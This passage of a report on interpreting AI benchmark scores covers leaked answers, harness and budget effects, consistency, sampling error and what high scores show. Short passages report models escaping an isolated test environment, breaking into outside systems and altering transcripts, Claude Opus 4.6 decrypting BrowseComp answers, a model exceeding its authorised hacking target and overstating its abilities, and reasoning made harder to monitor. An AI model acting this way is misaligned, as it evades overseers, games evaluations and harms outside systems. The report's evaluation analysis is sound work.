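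Most published scores come without such a check. Angulo and colleagues had two people examine 41 documents that report test results, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination. The two reviewers often disagreed about whether a question applied to a document, including questions about leaks during a test, so the audit can't show precisely how often developers check.

Finding a leak depends on having complete logs and a good way to search them. Anthropic's first check missed some cases even though the company had full access to its own logs. When a company publishes only a score, outsiders have no logs to search.

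Fixed document collections such as BrowseComp-Plus avoid live search, as long as the agent can't get around the restriction. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. Accounts differ on whether the models gained access to an answer key, but investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. When agents are capable of this, evaluators also need records that the agents can't change.

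## How the harness and the computing budget change a score

A GAIA or BrowseComp score measures a model together with its harness. Changing the harness can move the score by more than 40 points, even with the same model and questions.

### One model in two harnesses

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* page shows how much a GAIA score can depend on the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 123 of the 165 public questions correctly (74.5%) for $178 in the project's general-purpose harness, but only 51 (30.9%) for $452 in Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. Each correct answer cost $1.45 in the first harness and $8.86 in the second.

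The general-purpose harness has the model plan every four steps and allows up to 200 steps per question. Its tools include Google search, a web browser, Python, a command line, a file editor and a second model for questions about images. Open Deep Research is a more specialized harness for web research. The table compares the two harnesses for several models, using figures from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and the project's page on *HF Open Deep Research*.

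| Model | General-purpose harness | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% for $178 | 30.9% for $452 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 58.2% for $73 | 47.9% for $81 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 54.5% for $59 | 55.8% for $185 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% for $74 | 50.3% for $110 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7% for $8 | 19.4% for $19 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% for $273 | 57.6% for $1,686 |

Neither harness is better for every model. GPT-4.1 did equally well in both, while Claude Opus 4 scored almost twice as high in Open Deep Research. The harness also changes which model scores higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats GPT-4.1 by 25 points in the general-purpose harness but trails it by 19 in Open Deep Research.

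The reasons for these gaps are unclear, because the project's analysis of agent logs didn't cover GAIA. On three other tests, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed, so some low scores may reflect software faults. Claude Opus 4's 30.3% could be one of them, because it scored 64.8% in the same harness at high reasoning effort and *GAIA Benchmark* lists only one run of each configuration.

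### How many searches the agent can make

Most harnesses limit how long an agent can work on a question. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026) shows how much this limit matters. OpenRouter, which sells access to AI models and search services, tested each model with different limits on the number of turns in which it could search. The table shows accuracy and average cost per question with Perplexity as the search engine.

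| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.8% ($0.14) | 66.5% ($0.51) | 89.0% ($0.99) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3% ($0.20) | 65.2% ($0.29) | 82.4% ($0.50) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7% ($0.02) | 57.0% ($0.04) | 74.0% ($0.10) |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above Claude Opus 5 with one turn, about the same at five turns, and lower at 25, so a single ranking of the two models would be misleading. The search engine also affected scores, as it did on BrowseComp-Plus. With Exa instead of Perplexity, Opus 5 scored 82.2% at 25 turns.

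These agents saw only excerpts from search results and couldn't open full pages, so their scores aren't comparable with those of ordinary browsing agents. The scores with one turn are low partly because a model can use its only turn to search and never give an answer, as happened in one run that OpenRouter published.

Some harnesses let a model request several searches in one turn, so a limit of 10 turns can mean 10 searches in one harness and 30 in another. *W&D* (2026), a study of such parallel requests on BrowseComp, found that with a limit of 10 turns, accuracy kept rising as the agent made more requests per turn. With a limit of 100 turns, a moderate number of requests per turn worked best.

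A low limit on tool calls can also make a capable model look weak. Wang and colleagues allowed at most 40 per question on EvoBrowseComp. They inspected DeepSeek-V4's disappointing results and found that it had exceeded the limit on many questions.

Anthropic instead limits the total number of tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 finished most BrowseComp questions without reaching the limit, but raising it from one million to ten million tokens helped substantially on the hardest ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't benefit from a higher limit. A larger budget helps only if the model can keep searching productively, so budget alone doesn't explain the gaps between models. At the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 scored about 20 points higher than Opus 4.5.

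### What the agent keeps of its history

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Windows of 128,000 or 200,000 tokens are common in these tests, and a long search can easily fill one. In a plain loop, the harness keeps every query and every page until there is no room left, and the attempt may end without an answer. Developers have several ways to avoid this:

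- **Summarizing:** The harness replaces older steps with a summary and keeps the latest ones in full. Anthropic calls its version compaction.
- **Folding:** The model works on part of the question separately, and only a short summary of that work goes back into the main history.
- **Discarding:** The harness deletes all earlier searches and results, and the model starts again from the question.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) compared ways of managing an agent's history on BrowseComp, using the same model, GLM-5.0. The model scored 44.6% with a plain loop, 54.2% when the harness kept the latest steps plus a summary, and 60.0% with a folding method called FoldAgent. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, switching off history management lowered the BrowseComp score by 10.7 points. No other choice the developers varied at that stage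 of training had a larger effect.

*Rufus-Air* argues that the discarding method, which DeepSeek and others have used for their published scores, turns a large budget into repeated independent attempts. The paper therefore evaluates a single attempt with a fixed budget. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a model searches. But discarding doesn't give the agent any information about the answer key, and a user could run the agent the same way.

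Restarting an agent when its context window fills raises scores less in practice than it could in theory. If an agent had a 40% chance of finding the answer before its window filled, and otherwise gave no answer, it would succeed 78% of the time with up to two restarts (1 − 0.6³). In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), restarting raised Qwen3.5-122B's BrowseComp score from 40.25% to 46.50%. Only about 15% of the model's original attempts had overflowed the window, and a fresh start doesn't help if the agent repeats the same unsuccessful searches.

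### Several agents at once

Dividing the work is another way to get around the limit of the context window. In Anthropic's set-up, an orchestrator agent with no search tools splits up the question and assigns the parts to subagents. Each subagent can search, open pages and run code in its own window of 200,000 tokens. For the invented limpet question, one subagent could search old election reports while another looked for biologists who had rowed in national championships. The orchestrator would receive their findings but not every page they had opened.

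The table shows BrowseComp scores for three Claude models. R&D World (2026) took the figures for the two newer models from Anthropic's system card.

| Model | One agent | Several agents | Gain as a share of missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.73% | 86.57% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

Opus 4.6's gain amounts to 36 questions. It would have been 28 if Anthropic had marked leaked answers wrong for both scores, instead of rerunning the questions for one of them.

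The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dividing the work and how much from extra computing. The single agent could use up to ten million tokens. The orchestrator had a limit of one million, but its subagents used tokens of their own.

*Argus* (2026) provides better evidence that coordinating searchers helps beyond the extra searching. Its system runs several searchers in parallel, and a "navigator" assembles their evidence. With eight searchers, it beat a majority vote among eight separate searchers by at least 3.8 points on each of the three models tested.

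*Argus* also found that accuracy grew roughly log-linearly with the number of tokens the searchers used, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. If each doubling added three points, for example, a budget 64 times as large would add 18, because 64 is six doublings. Gaining another three points would require doubling that larger budget again.

### Several attempts and one final answer

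A system can also attempt a question several times and choose among the answers. The simplest method is a majority vote. A weighted vote usually gives more weight to answers with higher stated confidence. Best-of-N selection keeps only the highest-rated answer, and the rating can also be the model's confidence.

*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* compared these methods on BrowseComp, using Qwen3.5-122B with the discarding method.

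| Method | 2 attempts | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.31% | 51.85% |
| Weighted vote | 53.45% | 58.40% |
| Best-of-N selection | 53.43% | 58.60% |
| An agent that examines the attempts | 56.00% | 61.33% |
| At least one attempt correct | 56.07% | 63.90% |

A single attempt scored 46.50%. A vote between two attempts can't improve on this, because two different answers always tie. With four attempts, a vote still misses many correct answers that appear only once. Confidence in each answer helps identify them. An agent that examines the records of the attempts does better still, gaining 14.83 of the 17.40 points possible with four attempts, or about 85%.

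The last row gives pass@4, the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in four attempts, and also shows how similar the attempts were. If every question had the same 46.5% chance of success on each independent attempt, pass@4 would be about 92%, not 64%. Much of the model's failure was on questions it missed all four times.

Choosing answers by confidence may help less on GAIA because, in Princeton's tests, the most accurate agent's confidence poorly predicted which of its answers were right.

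### What a score costs

Four attempts cost about four times as much as one, so it is hard to judge value for money from a score without knowing the cost. In OpenRouter's tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 77.0% on a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions for under eight cents per question. Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0% at about 13 times the cost. At those rates, running all 1,266 questions would cost about $96 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $1,253 with Claude Opus 5.

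Spending more doesn't guarantee a higher score. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 28.5% with the Open Deep Research harness at a cost of $1,307, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 32.7% with the general-purpose harness for $7.80.

Dollar costs also go out of date. For what appears to be the same DeepSeek R1 run on GAIA, which scored 30.3%, *GAIA Benchmark* gives a cost of $5.47, while *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* gives $73.19, based on one provider's prices in September 2025. Token counts are therefore useful alongside dollar costs, although models from different companies split text into tokens differently.

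### Why reasoning length matters more on HLE

When a model takes HLE closed-book, the harness only sends the question and receives the response, so the main thing a developer can vary is how long the model reasons before answering.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* sorts responses from several reasoning models by length. Accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of length up to 2¹⁴ tokens (about 16,000), then fell. The paper concludes that a larger reasoning budget is not always best.

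This doesn't prove that reasoning beyond 16,000 tokens made the answers worse. Models tend to write more on hard questions, so the longest responses probably came from the hardest ones. A better test would give a model the same questions under several token limits.

Most newer experiments with reasoning effort use agent tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and found no improvement from higher effort in 21 of them. On the project's leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 70.9% on GAIA at high effort and 74.5% without it, a difference of six questions. But for Anthropic's models, high effort meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens, so these results provide little evidence about very long reasoning.

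The best setting also depends on the test. Anthropic switched off Opus 4.6's extended reasoning for BrowseComp because the model scored higher without it, but left it on for HLE. Without search, a model can only think further about what it already knows, rather than open another page to learn more.

The harness affects HLE scores when models use tools, but the gains from tools are moderate for newer models. In the figures that R&D World collected, Claude Mythos 5 rises from 59.0% to 64.5% with tools and Opus 4.8 from 49.8% to 57.9%.

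### Consistency over repeated runs

To measure how often an agent solves a question in some runs but not in others, which an average score hides, Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their 15 models five times on every public GAIA question. Their measure, outcome consistency, is

*C* = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p*_t − 1)²

Here *T* is the number of questions and *p*_t is the share of runs that solved question *t*. A question counts as 1 if the agent solved it in all five runs or in none. It counts as 0.36 if one run differed from the other four, and as 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

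Two agents on Princeton's page of GAIA results have fairly similar accuracy, at 68.5% and 62.8%, but their consistency (*C*) is 0.84 and 0.60. With five runs per question, the chance that one of two runs of the same question was right and the other wrong is ⅝ × (1 − *C*), which is 10% for the first agent and 25% for the second.

Consistency has to be read together with accuracy, because an agent can fail consistently. The most accurate agent on the page (79.2%) and the least accurate (12.9%) both have a consistency of 0.84.

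When an agent must succeed every time, the chance that several runs are all correct is a better measure. An agent with an 80% chance of solving a task on each independent run has only a 33% chance of solving it five times in a row (0.8⁵).

Larger models were not generally more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. The agents tended to take similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, and their computing use varied widely on GAIA.

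The real variation may be greater. Where possible, the researchers set the models' temperature to zero, which reduces randomness in the choice of words. They also used only one harness for GAIA, and another might give different results.

Rewording the questions had a larger effect on some agents. The agent with the highest overall reliability kept only 77% of its accuracy when GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, which would lower its score from 68.5% to about 53%. Some of the loss could come from paraphrases that changed a question's meaning, because a GAIA question can depend on a small detail of wording.

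### Sampling error

Even a perfectly consistent agent would get a somewhat different score on a new set of similar questions. The usual 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* questions is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

| Test | Questions | Score | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, public questions | 165 | 80% | ±6.1 |
| GAIA, public questions without attachments | 103 | 80% | ±7.7 |
| GAIA, withheld questions | 301 | 93% | ±2.9 |
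| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 85% | ±2.0 |
| BrowseComp, sample | 100 | 77% | ±8.2 |
| HLE | 2,500 | 50% | ±2.0 |

The margins in the *Nature* paper on HLE follow this formula. For GPT-5's 25.3% on 2,500 questions, it gives the published 1.7 points.

Running an agent again on the same questions changes its score by a smaller but still noticeable amount. On GAIA's 165 public questions, Princeton's figures imply that a single run will usually fall within about 3.4 points of the agent's long-run average if its consistency is 0.84, and within about 5.4 points if it is 0.60. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but doesn't make the questions more representative.

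When two systems answer the same questions, the margin for the gap between them depends on how often only one of them is right. If *b* questions are solved only by system B and *c* only by system C, the margin is

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

Suppose B solves 132 public GAIA questions and C solves 124, a gap of 4.8 points. If B solves everything C does plus eight more, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.3 points, so B is probably better on questions of this kind. If instead B solves 24 questions that C misses, and C solves 16 that B misses, the gap is the same but the margin of error is 7.5 points, and B's lead could easily be luck. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the developers publish results for each question.

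### What a published score must state

Evaluators can compare models fairly in two ways. They can run every model in the same harness, which measures how well each works in that harness but may favour some models, as the GAIA results show. Or they can let each developer use the harness that best suits its model, which compares complete systems rather than the models alone.

Many published tables do neither consistently. The developers of *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-focused model, acknowledge that the harness differs between models in their BrowseComp comparison, so the scores "are not strictly comparable". For readers to judge whether two scores are comparable, developers need to report:

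- the exact model version and its reasoning setting
- the harness, its tools and its search engine
- the limits on turns, tool calls and tokens, and whether the agent must give an answer when it reaches one
- how the harness shortens the history, and whether it restarts the search
- the number of agents and attempts, and how the system chooses its final answer
- the questions used, the marking method and any check for leaked answers
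- the number of complete runs, their average and spread, and whether the headline score is the best of several configurations
- the tokens used, the cost and the date of the prices
- the result for each question, in a form that doesn't reveal the answers

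## What a high score on each test has been found to show

By late 2026, several models had scored about 90% on BrowseComp, the best agent on GAIA had scored slightly above the human average, and the best HLE scores were around 65%. Other tests of the same models give some idea of which abilities come with such scores.

### Scores in late 2026

The table's BrowseComp scores and its HLE scores with tools come from OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. The HLE scores without tools come from Tabbit's summary of Anthropic's launch table for Claude Fable 5.1. The scores on HLE-Diamond, the refined set of 1,000 questions, come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the GAIA score comes from Hugging Face's leaderboard.

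| Test | Leading scores | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | GPT-6 Astra 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 90.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4% | September |
| GAIA, withheld questions | Best agent 93.4% | June |
| HLE with tools | Claude Fable 5.1 65.0%, Claude Fable 5 63.8%, Claude Opus 5 63.6% | September |
| HLE without tools | Claude Fable 5.1 60.9%, Claude Fable 5 57.8%, Claude Opus 5 56.6% | September |
| HLE-Diamond without tools | Claude Opus 5.5 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64%, Claude Fable 5.1 60% | October |

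Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on HLE-Diamond, so both probably score above 68%.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models by much more on HLE-Diamond than on BrowseComp. The best open-weight model on HLE-Diamond was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its developer had not yet released for download. It scored 37%, 31 points behind Opus 5.5. On OpenRouter's sample of BrowseComp questions, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5. Smaller models store fewer facts, but search can make up for some of that.

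Most of these scores come from expensive settings. OpenAI's table gives each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which includes HLE-Diamond, Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, at a tenth of the cost. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on the same index. Anyone using a model at cheaper settings should expect lower performance than the published score.

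### Which tests are close to saturation

GAIA is saturated, and BrowseComp nearly is. GPT-6 Astra missed about 108 of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions. If 5% of the answer keys are faulty, as the check of BrowseComp-Plus suggests, about 63 of those misses may be unavoidable. A better agent could then improve on only the remaining 45 or so.

The leading BrowseComp scores are also too close together to rank the models. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026), Anthropic sells each version of one model under two names, Fable with strict safeguards and Mythos with looser ones. Fable 5 scored 87.4% on BrowseComp and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. This 0.6-point gap between two scores from the same underlying model is almost as large as GPT-6 Astra's 0.7-point lead over Opus 5.

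HLE scores have more room to rise, since the best score with tools is almost 20 points, or about 490 questions, below the organisers' estimated ceiling of about 85%. Artificial Analysis still replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond.

### Who still reports them

Developers have started to leave the three tests out of their announcements. Google DeepMind's results table for Gemini 4 has 17 rows, with none for BrowseComp, GAIA or HLE. HLE-Diamond appears only indirectly, as part of the Intelligence Index. For an earlier model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports results on HLE-Verified, the corrected version of HLE. The best score in that row is 53.6%.

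OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes BrowseComp and HLE with tools but not GAIA. Artificial Analysis lists neither BrowseComp nor GAIA among the tests it runs. Current GAIA scores therefore come mostly from agent developers, who choose their own harness.

### Whether the tests rank systems alike

OpenAI's table allows a direct comparison of BrowseComp, HLE and tests in which agents do longer jobs. Agents' Last Exam covers multi-step professional work. AutomationBench has agents carry out business processes in simulated office software. Terminal-Bench-Science gives them research tasks to complete on the command line. A dash means the table has no score.

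| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 91.5% | 90.8% | 90.4% | 87.4% | – |
| HLE with tools | 57.2% | 63.6% | – | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 48.7% | – |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 26.9% | 18.1% | 17.4% | 31.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 64.6% | 30.0% | 22.4% | 21.4% | 52.6% |

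The three models with scores on both BrowseComp and HLE rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Some of this is noise, since Fable 5 leads Opus 5 on HLE by only about five questions. But GPT-6 Astra answered about 52 more BrowseComp questions correctly than Fable 5 and about 165 fewer HLE questions, and those differences are too large to be noise.

Scores on BrowseComp and HLE are more closely correlated within one company's models. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored 83.7%, 84.3%, 87.4% and 90.8% on BrowseComp, and 53.0%, 57.9%, 63.8% and 63.6% on HLE with tools. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Adding GPT-6 Astra lowers it to 0.51. Five models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the drop is consistent with newer models improving at nearly everything while each company's models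 keep their own strengths. That general improvement alone would produce a high correlation across several years of models, so a high correlation would be little help in judging which of two current models is better at searching.

The ranking of models can change between versions of HLE. Fable 5.1 beats GPT-6 Astra by almost eight points on the original with tools, but trails it by four on HLE-Diamond without tools. The two comparisons used different questions and tools, and different companies ran them. Anthropic's safeguards may also have contributed to the reversal, because they can pass a question to another model, whose answer then counts towards Fable's score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, the safeguards passed about 8% of tasks to the older Opus 4.8, mostly scientific questions from tests such as HLE.

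GAIA's model rankings are harder to compare with BrowseComp's because its leaderboard ranks complete agents, and changing the harness can reverse the order of two models, as it does for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Whether GAIA and BrowseComp rank those two models in the same order therefore depends on the harness.

### HLE: knowing a lot and admitting ignorance

A high closed-book score on HLE is good evidence that a model knows a lot of specialist material. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra come first and second on HLE-Diamond, and also on the accuracy measure of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. AA-Omniscience has its own 3,000 questions, most of them private, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the match.

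The overall score on HLE-Diamond still mixes two abilities, reasoning and knowledge. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but Opus scored 58% on the knowledge questions and Astra 50%, so the four-point gap between their overall scores comes entirely from knowledge. On this evidence, there is no reason to prefer Opus for long derivations.

Higher accuracy doesn't make a model better at declining questions it can't answer. AA-Omniscience lets models decline to answer. Its hallucination rate takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and gives the share on which the model answered wrongly instead of declining. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for accuracy, but its hallucination rate was 59% at maximum effort. In October, Artificial Analysis had reported rates of 50% for Opus 5.5, which then led HLE-Diamond, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which was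 not in the top three on that test.

Two models with the same score can differ greatly in how far a user can rely on their answers. Suppose each scores 60% on 1,000 questions. Of the 400 questions it doesn't get right, one model guesses wrongly on 59% and declines to answer the rest. It gives 236 wrong answers, which are 28% of all the answers it gives. The other guesses wrongly on only 4% of its 400, so it gives 16 wrong answers, fewer than 3% of its total.

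One of the two abilities can also improve from one version to the next while the other gets worse. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the HLE score without tools rose from 57.8% to 60.9%, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 tried to answer more questions and got more of them right, but the extra wrong answers cancelled the gain in the combined AA-Omniscience score.

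HLE does provide some relevant evidence, because models state their confidence in each answer. In Scale AI's May 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 46.4%, with a calibration error of 51%. GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy was two percentage points lower, but its calibration error was also lower, at 38%. The results tables published at model launches usually give only accuracy.

A high HLE score also does not show that a model can do scientific work, as HLE's organisers warned. Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5 are within 1.4 points of each other on HLE with tools, but they scored 52.6%, 21.4% and 30.0% on the research tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest HLE score of the four models and the highest Terminal-Bench-Science score. Differences in harness have too little effect to explain this. When Anthropic reran Fable 5 and Opus 5 in its own harness, Fable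 5 moved from 21.4% to 24.7% and Opus 5 from 30.0% to 29.0%.

The models' ranking by HLE score doesn't hold even in mathematics, HLE's largest subject. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, Fable 5.1 87.8% and Opus 5 73.2%. Weak knowledge in other fields may be lowering Astra's HLE score, which would fit its results on HLE-Diamond.

### GAIA: ordinary tasks and consistency

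The best GAIA agents can complete ordinary research tasks about as often as careful people do. This is the most direct of the inferences, since the questions are samples of such tasks and the answers to the leaderboard's questions are not public. A score above 90% does not show that an agent will get simple tasks right every time.

Google DeepMind tested something close to this in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) aimed to measure how consistently models succeed at tasks that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

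The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original prompt and three close variants, which change such things as the wording, the objects or the layout. The researchers tested 18 models. Besides pass@1 on single prompts, they reported two measures for whole families:

- **family pass@4:** how often a model gets at least one of the four prompts in a family right
- **family pass⁴:** how often it gets all four right

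The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% on family pass@4. But they got the whole family right only 85.8% of the time on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The weakest of the 18 models had an 80-point gap between the two family measures.

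Most of the drop among the best models would occur even if their errors were independent. A model with a 97% chance of getting each prompt right would then get all four right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and the top models did a little worse than that. They solved at least one prompt in every family, so their errors look more like occasional lapses than tasks they can't do. Such lapses are harder for a user to plan around.

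Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. This is relevant to GAIA because many of its questions involve images.

Two features of the test limit the comparison. First, like HLE's organisers, Kelly and colleagues selected for failure, keeping an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to people. The error rates therefore reflect models' known weak spots more than their performance on easy tasks in general. Second, the models answered in one turn without tools, while a GAIA agent can enlarge an image, run code to count something or look at a page again. These steps could catch some lapses, but a long task also gives an agent more chances to make them.

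A high GAIA score also shows little about how well an agent copes when things change while it works, because GAIA's environment mostly stays the same until the agent has answered. In its successor, Gaia2, agents act in a simulated phone where new events can arrive partway through a task. The best early score was 42%, by GPT-5. That model dates from August 2025, so its score doesn't show what current agents can do. But acting in software is still difficult for them. The best AutomationBench score in Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 4 is 53.9%, by Gemini 4 Carbon.

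### BrowseComp: finding a fact and doing research

The evidence that scores predict how agents will compare at longer jobs is stronger for BrowseComp than for HLE. The four models for which OpenAI gives scores rank in the same order on BrowseComp, Agents' Last Exam, AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench-Science: GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5. If the orders were unrelated, each of the other three tests would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching BrowseComp's order.

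This is partly luck, because the BrowseComp gaps between the first three are smaller than the margin of error. The other three tests are also likely to agree with each other, so they don't count as three separate confirmations. But planning a long search, keeping track of what has been tried and changing direction are useful in most work that agents do, so a test of these skills probably predicts performance on at least some other tasks.

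The size of a BrowseComp score is a much worse guide, because models with similar scores near the top of a saturated test can differ greatly in ability. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are 1.1 points apart on BrowseComp, or about 14 questions, but Astra scored more than twice as high on AutomationBench and almost three times as high on Terminal-Bench-Science.

An agent that scores about 90% on BrowseComp can't necessarily do 90% of what a researcher or analyst would ask of it. Fable 5 scored 87.4% on BrowseComp, but Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that it scored 45.0% on APEX-Agents, which sets long professional-services tasks involving several applications. It came second to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper kind of model, though the 4.6-point gap is not much larger than either model's margin of error. The low score doesn't show that Fable 5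 searched badly, because APEX-Agents tests much more than search, including the work that remains after the facts have been found.

BrowseComp also leaves out much of what makes research hard. The question writer has already decided what is worth finding, and the clues let an agent check its answer. An analyst usually has to decide what to look for, and judge whether a report is good enough without such clues.

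Broad rankings don't show which model is better at professional work either. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index and GPT-6.2 Astra second. But OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Fable 5.2's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

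### Side effects, honesty and harmful actions

All three tests score only the final answer, so a high score does not show whether the agent avoided side effects and harmful actions or described its work honestly. An agent could delete a user's files while working on a GAIA question and still get the point. The BrowseComp answers that Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted would have counted as correct if Anthropic had not searched the logs separately.

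Models with nearly the same BrowseComp score can differ widely in other ways, as OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show. On OpenAI's internal test of safety in computer use, where lower is better, Astra scored 2.4% and Sol 22.0%. In another test, which gave the models a difficult or impossible hacking task without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol went beyond the target it had permission to attack 48% of the time, while Astra never did. Sol was also about three times as likely as Astra to make false claims about what it was able to do.

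OpenAI ran these tests on its own new product. It chose the computer-use tasks because they tend to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates will be lower in normal use. The harness affects these results too. With an added system that reviews the agent's actions, the two models scored 1.8% and 4.3% on the computer-use test, a much smaller gap than without it.

Some newer tests build such checks into the score. In the version of AutomationBench that Artificial Analysis runs, an agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks any rule it was given, however much of the task it completed. Artificial Analysis also runs a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, in which each finished document is checked against the source files. A document that contains a serious fabrication scores zero, even if it meets every other requirement.

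Doing the same for BrowseComp or GAIA would mean examining the agent's record of its work as well as its answer, and those records may become less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps.
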